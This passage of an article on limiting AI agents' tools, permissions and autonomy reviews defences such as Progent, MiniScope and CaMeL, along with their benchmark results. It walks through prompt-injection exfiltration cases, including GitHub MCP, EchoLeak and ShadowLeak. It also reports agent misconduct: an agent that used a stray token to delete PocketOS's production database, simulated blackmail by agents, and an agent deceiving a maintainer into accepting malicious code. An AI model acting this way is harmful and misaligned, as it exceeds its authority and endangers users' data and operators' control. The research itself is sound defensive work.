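On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every request for more access was approved. Manual review reduced it to 0%, but that result assumes a reviewer who always rejects a malicious address, and real people are far less reliable. Since so few attacks succeeded without any review, this design relies much less on attentive reviewers for its safety than one that asks about every action. Only 6% of the rule changes needed approval. Three kinds of attack designed to get around Progent raised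 the success rate only slightly.

On ASB, a harder second test, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions looked closely related to the user's task. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent examines only tool calls, so an attack that changes only the agent's answer to its user gets through. It also warns that planted text may lead to looser rules, and the approval step prevents this only if the approver refuses.

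*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) limits permissions instead of individual calls. The agent submits a plan, and MiniScope works out the smallest set of permissions that covers it, using the permission groups that services such as Gmail already publish. It then asks the user for any permissions the agent lacks. MiniScope withholds the user's real credentials from the agent and checks each call before passing it on.

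Finding the smallest set of permissions is hard because more than one permission can authorise the same operation, as is the case for 24 of the 37 operations in Google Calendar. When Zhu and colleagues tested language models on this task, leading commercial models found the best set 70–83% of the time and two open models 20–34%. Product developers also make mistakes. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested permissions covering 50 operations when its advertised features needed 32, and the extra operations included changing and deleting mail.

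"Smallest" here means allowing the fewest operations, so permission to delete a mailbox could count as smaller than permission to read it in five ways. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* notes that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether their best set is unique. MiniScope also doesn't stop misuse within a permission the user has granted. For example, permission to post on Slack typically covers messages to anyone in the workspace.

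Zhu and colleagues report neither how many attacks MiniScope stops nor how many tasks agents complete with it, so its benefits are harder to judge than Progent's. They did find that it increased the average time for requests involving several services from 4.9 to 5.2 seconds, compared with 20.5 seconds when GPT-5 chose the permissions. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. A user who always chose "always allow" soon stopped getting questions, but only because the agent then held every permission it had requested.

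### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Google Research released in 2025, limits how much the material an agent reads can influence its actions. A planning model that sees only the user's request writes a program for the task. Material the agent fetches later can supply values for that program but can't change its steps. Before each tool call, CaMeL also checks where the values came from, so it can refuse to send private data to an address that appeared in a stranger's email.

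The drawback is that many legitimate tasks depend on values from outside sources. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. The notice raises the rent from 1,100 to 1,200, but an attacker could also plant text in it. In tests reported in *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL refused the correct new rent, probably because the amount came from the notice. Progent allowed the correct amount but would also have allowed payments of 0 and 0.01. Across all 97 tasks, adding CaMeL reduced completion from 86.6% to 64.9% with Claude Sonnet 5 as the agent, but only from 77.3% to 73.2% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

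*Authority Is Not a String* applies a similar idea to coding agents, fixing the permissions for the whole task before the agent reads any file in the repository. This works only to the extent that someone can predict the task's needs from the request, and a request to fix a failing build may not reveal which files are broken.

### What remains open behind a limit

An attack success rate depends on the model as well as the limit. If the model ignores a planted instruction, it never makes the harmful call, so the test doesn't show whether the limit would have blocked it. For example, AgentDojo's standard attack no longer succeeds against the newer agent that Sharma and colleagues used, even without any defence, so a success rate of 0% with a defence would not show that the defence works.

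Sharma and colleagues therefore test directly which tool calls the defence would allow at different points in a task. For each AgentDojo task, they construct calls that the task needs and calls that it doesn't, giving 10,471 tests in all. Their main score is the share of unneeded calls the defence allows, weighted by the harm they could do. Reading the wrong file counts as 1, a reversible action that affects someone else as 3, an irreversible action that affects only the user as 9, and an irreversible action that affects others or moves money as 27. They also count the AgentDojo attacks for which the defence would allow every call the attack needs.

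Two of the five defences compared work in other ways. Permission Assistant uses a model to predict whether the user would permit each call. AC4A has a model write one access policy at the start of each task. Claude Sonnet 5 made the decisions or wrote the rules in every row of the table.

| Defence | Unneeded calls allowed, weighted by harm | Attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without → with it | Legitimate optional calls refused |
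|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% → 74.2% | 8.8% |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% → 64.9% | 41.5% |
| Progent | 10.3% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% → 87.6% | 22.7% |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% → 50.5% | 30.9% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 30.1% | 74 of 581 | 92.4% → 89.0% | 1.3–2.5% of a smaller set |

For comparison, a perfect list of the tools each task needs, with no control over how the agent uses them, would allow 35.5% of the weighted unneeded calls and 99 of the 609 attacks (16%). Debenedetti and colleagues similarly found that the task's own tools were enough to carry out the attack in 17% of cases. Restricting tool breadth alone therefore seems to leave about one in six attacks possible on this test, even with a perfect list. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the common agent frameworks it audited can restrict which tools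 an agent has but don't authorise each call by default.

The table also suggests that safety and usefulness don't trade off at a fixed rate. Progent and AC4A leave almost the same amount of unneeded access open, but agents' task completion rate is 37 percentage points higher with Progent. AC4A loses tasks because its policies fit the tasks badly, not because the policies are tighter. Progent gets some of its advantage from changing its rules as the task proceeds. When Sharma and colleagues froze Progent's initial rules, the weighted share of unneeded calls it allowed rose from 10.3% to 16%, while the number of tasks with every necessary call allowed barely changed (72 of 92 instead of 70). Narrowing access during a task can evidently make an agent safer with almost no loss of usefulness.

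The order of the top four rows is uncertain because their margins of error overlap and AC4A's score ranged from 9.6% to 13.6% across repeats of the same test. AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of the labels that mark a call as needed or not, and the rest depend on the researchers' rules. Auto mode's figure is high partly because it is designed to focus on destructive and irreversible actions, so it lets many unnecessary reads pass. But it would also have allowed 13% of the attacks.

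### What the tests leave out

Surapani and colleagues argue that tests of authorisation should also count false refusals, the burden on users and delay. The evidence on all three is incomplete. Sharma and colleagues measure refusals but not delay. Zhu and colleagues measure delay and simulate the burden on users, but don't report completed tasks. Shi and colleagues' 6% is a share of rule changes and Zhu and colleagues' 18–60% is a share of user requests, so comparing them doesn't show which system would interrupt a person more often.

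False refusals matter more as tasks get longer. Suppose a limit wrongly refuses 2% of the calls a task needs, independently, and one refusal is enough to stop the task. An agent would then complete 92% of tasks with four necessary calls but only 36% of those with fifty (0.98⁵⁰). AgentDojo's longest tasks take 18 calls, so a limit that stops few tasks there could stop many more when an agent works for hours. Some agents would find a way around a refusal, but they might do so by using a more powerful tool.

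Test tasks may also make outside instructions look more dangerous than they usually are. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer test, AgentDyn, with longer tasks in areas such as shopping and GitHub, some of which include helpful instructions from third parties. Making an agent ignore everything third parties write would block attacks in such a test, but it might also stop the agent from following a shop's instructions for returning a parcel.

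A success rate also doesn't measure the size of the loss. An attack that steals one file counts the same as one that steals all of the user's files, so the rate may not show the benefit of a narrower access token. Sharma and colleagues weight kinds of harm differently, but give sending $10 the same weight as sending $10,000. Surapani and colleagues count limiting the combined effect of many actions among the main unsolved problems.

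### The missing experiment

Testing whether joint bounds keep an agent safe requires varying tool breadth, autonomy and permissions both separately and together. The studies so far mostly change one at a time. The tool filter and causal gating change which tools the agent sees, and MiniScope changes its permissions. Shi and colleagues come closer by comparing four approval settings under the same system of rules, but those settings determine who approves new access, not who approves the agent's actions. Parkinson and colleagues combine two interventions in their test of privilege labels, but both change only what the agent is told. None of these studies varies all three independently, and there may not yet be an experiment that does.

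A basic test would run the same agent on the same tasks, against attackers with the same goals, under all eight combinations of three choices: narrow or broad tools, approval of consequential actions or none, and access to one resource or to everything its user can reach. The tester would record completed tasks, harmful actions, the size of each loss, and the number and length of interruptions. Some runs should include no attacker, since agents also overstep their instructions without one.

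Evaluators can learn how the risks interact only by testing looser limits in combination. Suppose serious harm occurs in 1% of runs when everything is tightly limited, in 2% when only autonomy is high, and in 2% when only permissions are broad. With both high, the rate could be 3% if the risks simply add up, 4% if each change doubles the risk, or 20% if most serious harms need both. Tests that loosen one limit at a time would give the same results in all three cases. A score that adds up grades for each limit would be about right in the first case but would dangerously underestimate the risk in the last.

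A large jump would be the most worrying result and also the easiest to detect. Detecting a jump to 20% would take fewer than 100 runs in each of the four settings, while distinguishing 4% from 3% would take roughly 7,000 per setting, or 28,000 in total, assuming independent runs. The 13,600 runs that Parkinson and colleagues made on hosted models cost only about $118. Those runs were short, so realistic tasks would cost far more, and testers would need a wide range of tasks because failures tend to cluster on the same ones. Still, cost alone doesn't explain why the experiment hasn't been done.

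Autonomy would be the hardest of the three to vary, because human reviewers would tire long before the runs finished. One solution is a simulated reviewer that catches a fixed share of dangerous actions, such as the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for people or the 89% for auto mode. The attackers would also have to adapt to each setting, since fixed attacks could make a setting look safe when another route was still open.

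## How can narrow tools still cause broad harm?

Nobody has run that experiment yet, but several documented failures show how an agent can do far more damage than its tools seem to allow. In most of them, someone judged a tool or credential by its intended use and overlooked what else it could do.

### A small job with a large credential

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack on the GitHub assistant. The security company's researchers set up a public repository for a simple Pacman game and private repositories with personal information about the owner. In the public repository, where anyone can report a bug, they planted an issue containing instructions for an AI agent. When the owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent followed those instructions, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the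 Pacman project. Anyone could then read the names of private projects, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

The researchers used their own demonstration accounts, so nobody lost anything. Invariant Labs found no bug in GitHub's server and points out that GitHub can't solve the problem alone. The assistant's tools worked only on GitHub, and its task concerned one public repository, but its login also covered the private ones. Claude Desktop, the program the researchers used, asks before each tool call by default, but many users choose "Always Allow", which removes the limit on autonomy as well.

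A correct joint bound would have prevented this leak. Parkinson and colleagues note that a fine-grained token with read access to that one repository would have been enough. Either half of this restriction would have worked, because the agent needed access to the private repositories to have anything to publish and write access to open the pull request. Limiting the token to one repository is more useful, because it would still protect the private code if the next task required write access.

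Invariant Labs suggests keeping the broad token but limiting the agent to one repository per session, a rule that its own software can enforce. That would also have stopped the leak, though it would hinder a user who wanted to copy a fix between projects. GitHub (2025) later began scanning agents' tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. Such a scanner would probably have missed the salary and the plan to move, because they don't look like credentials.

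PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses, suffered damage from a similar mismatch on 24 April 2026. Its founder, Crane, reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that a Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found credentials that didn't match. The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

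The agent searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed the agent to delete the production database. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups stored in the same volume. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and started rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered the deleted data within days, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

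The two companies disagree about the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious. Both could be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes each work in only one workspace, project or environment, but only a separate login method for third-party apps seems to limit what the holder can do there. So even a narrower token, created to manage the production system's domains, might still have been able to delete its database.

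In this case the agent's tools weren't narrow, since it could search files and run commands. The token had a narrow purpose, and nobody had deliberately given it to the agent. An operator who listed only the agent's assigned credentials would have missed this token. The leasing system designed by Parkinson and colleagues would have charged nothing for the deletion.

A joint bound based on the agent's real authority would have caught the problem. An agent that can run any command, holds an account-wide token and needs no approval to delete data is high on tools, permissions and autonomy. But the operator would first have had to search the computer for stray tokens, or keep the agent away from files unrelated to its task. Cursor's rules and Crane's project rules both prohibited destructive actions unless the user asked for them, but these instructions were no substitute for a bound.

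Railway has since added a 48-hour delay to deletions made through its programming interface, and customers can undo a deletion during that time. Its dashboard already had this delay, but the older route that the agent used didn't. The delay helps even when an operator has misjudged how much authority an agent has, though it can't help with a leak.

### Reading as a way out

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their emails and files. It couldn't send email on its own, so it resembled OWASP's mail assistant with its sending function removed. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could still use it to steal data, a flaw they called EchoLeak.

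*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. An attacker sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asks Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieves the email along with the company's own material. The planted instructions make Copilot include an image in its answer, with the confidential information in the image's web address. The employee's app automatically requests the image to display it, which sends the information to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to click anything and may see only a broken image.

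Microsoft had three defences against this. One filter looked for planted instructions, another removed outside links from answers, and a list of approved sites limited where images could come from. The attack got past all three. The approved list failed because it included a Microsoft Teams service that fetched pages from other sites on request. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May 2025, before Aim Security published it in June. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

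An agent that can only read can still leak data. EchoLeak was especially hard to anticipate from a list of Copilot's tools, because the app displaying Copilot's answer, rather than Copilot itself, made the request that sent the data out.

EchoLeak also shows that a limit based on severity scores can be unstable. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave the flaw a CVSS score of 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both described it as a flaw that an outsider could exploit without privileges or any action by the user. An operator who refused to run software with a flaw scored above 8 would have rejected the software under Microsoft's score but allowed it under the database's.

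Other products had related flaws. In ShadowLeak, a planted email could make ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a user's Gmail account and send what it found to an attacker's website. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company that monitored only its own computers and network might have missed it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025. In June 2026 Microsoft issued an identifier for SearchLeak, another set of flaws in Copilot. The Next Web reports that an attacker could have stolen emails, calendar entries and files after a user clicked one link on a genuine Microsoft domain.

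A rule against combining private data, untrusted text and external communication would have prevented EchoLeak, but only if the operator had counted displaying images as external communication. Microsoft evidently knew that images could leak data, since it restricted their sources, but it treated that restriction as sufficient when data could still get out. According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft's fixes reportedly included ways to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. This removes the untrusted text from the combination, but Copilot may then ignore a customer's email when an employee asks about that customer.

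OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a way to make automatic fetching safer while still letting agents read untrusted text. An agent can automatically fetch an address only if a separate web index, which has no access to users' conversations, has already found that exact address in public. An address that someone has just composed from a user's private data is very unlikely to be in the index. If an address isn't there, the agent has to try a different site or the user has to approve the request after a warning. OpenAI rejected a list of trusted sites as a complete solution, partly because a trusted site can redirect a request elsewhere.

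### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who runs someone else's program on confidential data and wants to be sure it can't pass the data to the program's owner. Preventing unauthorised access doesn't guarantee this, because the program needs the data to do its job and may have many ways to send it out.

Some of the ways a program can leak a customer's data are easy to predict, such as saving it in a file that the program's owner can read later. Others are much less obvious. If the owner receives a copy of the customer's bill, the program can hide information in the amount. It can also repeatedly speed up and slow down the computer so that another program can read a message from the changes. Lampson sorts these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which nobody intended for communication.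 EchoLeak's image request is most like the bill, because it had an ordinary reason to leave the system and could carry extra information.

Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, in which the program keeps nothing in memory between uses and never calls another program. This is impractical, since even a call to the operating system can leak something. A less strict rule lets the program call others if they are either under the same restrictions or trusted, meaning that they will neither leak the data nor help the restricted program leak it. The Teams service in EchoLeak belonged to Microsoft but failed this test, because it would pass a request on to an outsider's server.

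Lampson proposes that the customer determine what the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer could calculate the bill from published prices, so the program couldn't choose the amount. OpenAI's rule about public addresses similarly prevents the agent from composing an address and fetching it automatically. However, the agent can still choose among existing addresses, and that choice can reveal information. If it opens one of eight pages on a site, the site's owner can learn up to three bits, since 2³ = 8. The site that got Claude to spell out its user's name through a series of links exploited the same kind of choice.

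Where closing a channel is impractical, Lampson suggests limiting how much information it can carry. A bill in a fixed format, for example, might leak a few bits or tens of bits. Such a limit protects large secrets much better than small ones. A ten-digit phone number has 10¹⁰ possible values, so it takes about 33 bits (log₂ 10¹⁰). If each bill could carry that much, one bill could leak the phone number, while leaking a one-gigabyte database would take about 240 million bills.

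Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, although he thought people could list them and block them one by one. This is a serious problem for joint bounds because an agent's score includes only the channels that someone has noticed. An operator can calculate the score or enforce a ceiling perfectly and still be wrong about what the agent can do.

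### Safe servers, unsafe combinations

Companies often review MCP servers one at a time. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou et al., 2025) shows how much this can miss. The researchers searched 12,230 tools on 1,360 public servers for three abilities that an attacker needs to steal data. They used a language model to identify likely tools from their descriptions, then ran those tools and checked the results by hand.

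| Ability | Tools | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in outside text | 487 | 128 |
| Read private data | 406 | 155 |
| Send data out | 190 | 96 |
| All three | 2 | 2 |

A reviewer who rejected only servers with all three abilities would have rejected two of the 1,360. But an agent can use several servers at once, and there are about 1.9 million ways to pick one server for each ability (128 × 155 × 96). Most people would never install most of these combinations, and many wouldn't work well together. However, the counts are probably too low, because about 30% of the servers needed accounts that the researchers couldn't easily get.

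Zhao and colleagues tested ten combinations of popular tools in Cursor, which they set to run without approval. Nine combinations used randomly matched tools from different servers, and one used three tools from the same server. The researchers ran each combination ten times. A planted instruction led to a leak at least once in nine of the ten combinations, but the attack succeeded in only 36 of the 100 runs. The combination that never leaked included a tool for naming music collections, which was poorly suited to sending out someone's work plans.

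The model also made a big difference. When the researchers tested one common combination with several models and agent programs, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet resisted every attempt, while DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash leaked data in most runs. The attacks used only three wordings, though, so a determined attacker might have done better against the resistant models.

Combining tools can also cause harm when nobody is attacking. In *MCPHunt*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave agents ordinary office and programming tasks and access to eight trusted servers, including servers for files, databases and web browsing. They placed fake passwords and keys in the data and recorded where these ended up. For example, an agent writing a project report might read a settings file and copy the project's keys into the report. The agent needs permission to read the settings and to write the report, and neither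 step is harmful alone.

Some tasks told the agent to copy everything, which meant including credentials, so the researchers focused on tasks that asked for something like a summary or a script, which the agent could have produced without including credentials. Across five models, credentials crossed a boundary they shouldn't have in 11.5% to 41.3% of these runs. Many of the copies went into other files or databases on the same system, so these rates don't measure how often a stranger would obtain a password. But a copied key can end up where more people and programs can read it, as happened with the token used to delete PocketOS's database.

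The rate depended heavily on the route the data took. With GPT-5.4, it ranged from 0% on some routes to 74.4% on others. It was especially high for tasks that took data from a browser. Differences between routes explained more of the variation than differences between models. So when there is no attacker, changing how the tools pass data to each other may help more than using a more careful model.

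A ceiling on combinations would have prevented the leaks that Zhao and colleagues produced, if the operator had applied it to all the agent's servers together. This would be a serious restriction, because office assistants typically have web access, local files and email. The same ceiling wouldn't have prevented the copying in Li and colleagues' tests. Their agents read sensitive data and could write files, which the Rule of Two allows because they encountered no attacker's text.

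Preventing the copying would require limiting where particular data can go. In a small pilot with one model, Li and colleagues tried a guard that tracks credentials as they move between tools. Fewer credentials crossed boundaries, and the agent didn't appear to complete fewer tasks. Instructions to leave credentials out reduced the rate to 0.3% in the best case, but the effect varied between models, and general reminders did little.

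### Harm in the message itself

Better measurement would have exposed the danger in all these cases except the copied credentials, where the operator also needs to track the data. Measurement helps much less when the harm lies in what an agent writes. An agent with permission to email a company's customers can remind a customer about a bill, but it can also threaten the customer, lie to them or spread a false accusation about someone else. These messages can have the same sender, recipient and length, so a permission that covers only those details has to allow all of them or none.

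The best-known examples come from Anthropic's 2025 simulations. Stein cites them as cases of misaligned agents blackmailing their users, and notes that the agents could do this because they could send emails. The models are now old and the situations were invented, so the simulations are evidence that an agent can behave this way, not that it often does. They also show the limits of a list of approved recipients, which can keep an agent from sending stolen data to a stranger but not from blackmailing someone on the list.

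In a real case from 2026, an agent used deception to press an open-source maintainer to accept malicious code during the AISI tests. The agent had much more than a messaging tool, but it had no permission to approve the code, so it tried to persuade someone who did. No technical limit would have helped if the maintainer had believed its messages.

A joint bound would have prevented only part of this kind of harm. Limits on what an agent can read make blackmail harder, because a threat to reveal a secret is much more convincing if the agent knows one. But an agent needs only an audience to deceive or defame people. Limits on the number of messages and recipients can keep the damage small, but they don't prevent the first false accusation.

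Giving an agent less autonomy can help control what its messages say, because a person or another model can read each one before the agent sends it. A reviewer should be able to recognise a threat, but may miss a false statement about a customer's debts without checking the account. Reviewing 1,000 messages would also take a person more than five and a half hours, even at 20 seconds each, and few people would read carefully for that long.

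An operator can also let the agent choose from approved messages and fill in only a few details, such as a date and an amount. The operator can then write rules about those details, much as Lampson's customer determines the bill. The agent could still send a reminder to the wrong person or state the wrong amount, but it couldn't invent an accusation. This would suit appointment reminders but would be far too restrictive for an agent that has to answer complaints.

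Lampson noted that a program that does its job badly at least gives the customer evidence for a complaint, while one that leaks data usually leaves no sign of the leak. He saw no general technical solution to bad work short of certifying the program. A harmful message also leaves evidence, so an operator who keeps copies can investigate, apologise and correct a false claim. This works well for threats and insults but badly for a convincing lie, because the recipient has no reason to complain.

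### How much narrow tools still help

A supporter of joint bounds could fairly reply that narrow tools made these incidents less serious. Stein argues that the model determines how likely an agent is to misbehave, while its tools determine whether that misbehaviour leads to harmful actions. EchoLeak could reveal Copilot's data, but it did not let the attacker delete files or send emails in an employee's name.

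Narrower tools would have prevented some of the failures. With only the two reading tools it needed, the GitHub assistant couldn't have opened the pull request, however broad its token was. The PocketOS agent couldn't have used the token it found if its only tool had been for managing domains. Zhao and colleagues could confirm none of the three abilities in 91% of the tools they examined.

A fixed set of tools does not guarantee that an agent will do no harm. Abdelwahab recommends Railway's own MCP server to agents, partly because its tools are limited to a predefined set, and says that this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. GitHub's server also had a predefined set of tools, but an agent was able to publish private information because the set let it both read private repositories and write to public ones.

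The number of harms that narrow tools prevent is also a poor measure of the remaining risk. Suppose an agent could cause ten kinds of harm, each with a 0.1% chance of happening in a year. Nine would cost $1,000 each, and the tenth, a leak of the customer database, would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $1,009 a year (9 × $1 + $1,000). Tools that prevent the nine smaller harms eliminate 90% of the possibilities but reduce the expected loss by less than 1%, to $1,000. Preventing only the leak would reduce it to $9.

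## Do limits on each agent protect against many agents together?

Agents that each stay within their own limits can still do more damage together than their owner accepted. This can happen when many agents do the same thing at once, or when one agent gets another to use permissions that the first lacks. Many companies will face this risk because they will run a fleet, meaning a number of agents that work for the same person or organisation.

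### Fifty agents and one price alert

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, imagine a company with fifty purchasing agents. Each handles one product line and can place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order. The company tolerates $250,000 of exposure in a trading day. Normally the agents buy at different times and stay well within that amount. Then a supplier's price alert makes it sensible for every agent to buy immediately. If each placed a single order at its cap, the company would commit $2.5 million, even though every order passed its own check.

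The company wouldn't lose all of that money, because it could cancel some orders or get refunds. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore count the residual loss, which is what remains after every available cancellation, refund and recovery. In their simulation, the company recovers an average of 75% of an order's value, so it loses $3,750 on average from a typical $15,000 order. But one order in twenty loses more than 52% of its value. Each order counts against the budget at this 95th-percentile figure, so the $15,000 order uses $7,800 of the budget.

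This caution leaves a margin, because when the account is full at $250,000, the average loss on its orders is about $120,000 (250,000 × 0.25 ÷ 0.52), or 48% of the loss the company tolerates.

### One account for the whole fleet

Before an order goes through, a program outside the agents' control calculates the charge and checks three accounts. One belongs to the agent, one to its workflow (the larger job it is part of) and one to the whole company. If the charge would push any of them over its limit, the program refuses the order or refers it to someone who can approve an exception. Otherwise, it reserves the charge in all three accounts. The program makes the reservation permanent when the order goes ahead and releases it if the agent cancels.

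The program has to check each order and reserve the money for it in a single step. Suppose the company has $5,000 left to spend and two agents propose $4,000 orders at the same time. If the program checked both orders before reserving any money, both would pass and the account would end up $3,000 over its limit. With a single step, the first order leaves $1,000, so the program refuses the second.

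The agents can't decide how much their own actions count toward the limit either. The program identifies each action from the tool and service involved, and counts any action it doesn't recognise at the highest amount that could apply. Chen's system also sets these amounts outside the model, but it adds up only one agent's actions.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fleets of different sizes 300 times each. The table gives the average loss as a multiple of the $250,000 tolerance.

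| Agents | Individual limits only | With a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 |
| 50 | 2.4 | About 0.48 |
| 200 | 9.7 | About 0.48 |
| 1,000 | 48 | About 0.48 |

With fifty agents, losses exceeded the tolerance in all 300 runs under individual limits and in none under the shared budget. The 48-fold overshoot is so large partly because the tolerance stayed at $250,000 while the fleet grew. The loss per agent was about $12,000 at every fleet size, so if the tolerance had grown in proportion to the fleet, losses would always have been 2.4 times the tolerance. But running more agents doesn't by itself enable a company to bear larger losses.

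Smaller individual limits could also protect the company. Dividing $250,000 equally among fifty agents would give each a budget of $5,000, and together they could never exceed the total. However, a typical $15,000 order uses $7,800, so no agent could place even one, even when the other 49 bought nothing. A shared budget lets a busy agent use the amount that idle agents don't need.

The shared budget also limits an attacker who splits a large transfer into small ones. In the simulation, colluding agents tried to move $1.5 million in pieces below the cap. Individual limits let all of it through, while the shared budget stopped the attackers at $459,000 however finely they divided the transfer. When no agent could use more than 5% of the budget, the amount fell to $200,000. But a budget that refilled at the start of each period let through 72% of an attack spread over three periods.

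### What the shared budget costs

The shared budget let all routine orders through before the alert but only 14% of the orders that the alert triggered. Under the basic rule, the earliest orders get the remaining budget, whether or not they are the most useful. Once the budget is gone, routine orders also have to wait until it refills.

A larger budget lets more orders through but weakens the protection. With a budget of twice the tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. A safer option is to let someone approve a limited number of exceptions. With 50 exceptions allowed per period, 93% of the orders after the rush went through, and the exceptions added $75,000 of recorded exposure. But someone who has to judge 50 urgent orders may soon approve them all, as users of coding agents tend to do with the agents' requests.

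An attacker could also use up the company's budget to stop everyone else's work. When one workflow misbehaved, the others could complete only 48% of their work. Limiting that workflow to 60% of the budget let the others complete 89%.

A circuit breaker instead stops the whole fleet once losses reach a set amount. When it detected losses instantly, they averaged only 3% above the tolerance, and the agents could buy far more than under the shared budget. But when it detected them 50 time steps late, which was as long as the whole rush lasted, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance because the agents had already placed the orders. A breaker may therefore be good enough for losses that appear immediately, but not for a bad contract whose cost becomes clear a month later.

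### When the charges are wrong

The shared budget guarantees only that total charges stay within the limit, so actual losses can still exceed it if the charges are too low. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler halved every charge, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Doubling the budget had almost the same result, because either change lets agents place twice as many orders. Charges four times too high were safe but let through only 5% of the proposed spending. The company would quickly notice that its agents had stopped buying, but it might not notice that charges were too low until it had lost the money.

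The results were worse when colluding agents got their final transfers wrongly labelled as refundable. They could then move $1 million, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The program is supposed to prevent this by assigning the labels itself, but that works only if its list of tools and actions is correct.

The hardest problem is an event that makes every order riskier at once. Fifty agents that all bought at the peak might then have to cancel with the same few suppliers. In one test, the rush reduced the average recovery from 75% to 25% of an order's value, so the average loss was 75%, but the budget still charged for 52%. Losses exceeded the tolerance in 59% of runs, although the account appeared to be within its limit.

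Raising the charges during the rush helped only if the system detected the change almost immediately. With a five-step delay in a 50-step rush, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39% of runs. With a ten-step delay, the higher charges made no difference.

These results come from a simulation in which the researchers knew the true distribution of losses and could calculate the correct charges from it. A company would have to estimate the charges. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that this difference makes the budget look safer than it might be in practice, while the simulation's lack of refunds exaggerates how much useful work the budget blocks.

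### Agents that fail together

Real agents seem to act alike. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler examined 38,452 recorded runs from τ-bench and AgentDojo and found that an agent's actions on the outside world depended much more on its task than on which agent it was. When agents with different tasks encountered the same planted instruction, an average of 84% took the same kind of action. The researchers used only six broad labels, such as "pay" and "send", so some of the agreement may come from tasks that already required that kind of action. The records also don't include what the actions would have cost.

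Agents can also fail together because they run on the same model, as Stein warned. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), US Federal Reserve researchers writing in their own names, estimate how much this matters. They simulated customer-service agents and calculated how much money a company would have to set aside per agent to cover its recoverable financial losses 99% of the time.

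A company with one agent would need $2,245. With 256 agents that fail independently, it would need only $153 per agent, because few would fail at the same time. If all 256 share a model, it would need $782 per agent, or about $200,000 for the fleet instead of $39,000. The inputs are illustrative, so the five-to-one ratio isn't a forecast.

Testing agents one at a time wouldn't reveal this. When Nagaraj and Lee made failures more strongly correlated, every limit on a single agent still held, because correlation changes how many agents fail together, not how badly each one fails.

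They recommend reducing dependence on any one model before something goes wrong. This would help against a weakness that only one model has. It would help much less with the fifty purchasing agents, since the price alert would give any agent a good reason to buy, regardless of which model it ran on.

### Permissions that combine across agents

Agents with different jobs can also be dangerous together. Suppose a support agent can write tickets but can't touch the company's servers, while a maintenance agent reads the tickets and can erase a server. Each has the permissions its job needs. But an attacker who takes over the support agent can use a ticket to request that a server be erased, and the maintenance agent may do it. A single agent that combines harmless tools can pose the same danger, but here you wouldn't find it by reviewing either agent's permissions alone.

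*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes a principle called "least autonomy" for such cases. The principle covers an agent's "effective autonomy", which includes its own permissions and those of every agent it can influence, directly or through a chain of others. This is closer to authority than to autonomy in the usual sense. One agent may influence another if it can write something the other reads, or if the two can communicate directly. Parisel assumes that direct communication lets each influence the other, because even the answer to a simple request can contain a planted instruction.

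Not every link between agents matters, so Parisel measures how far apart two actions are within the organisation. The company's resources form a tree, with the whole company at the top, then its divisions, departments and smaller units. For actions on two different resources, the formula is:

blast radius = F ÷ 2²ᴰ⁺¹

D is the depth of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. F ranges from 1 to 2 and reflects the more sensitive of the two resources. Each extra level the resources share divides the result by four. If both actions affect the same resource, the blast radius is zero.

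In Parisel's example, Finance and Engineering are both part of Operations, while Legal belongs to a separate Corporate division. With F at 1.75, the results are:

| Location of the two resources | D | Blast radius |
|---|---|---|
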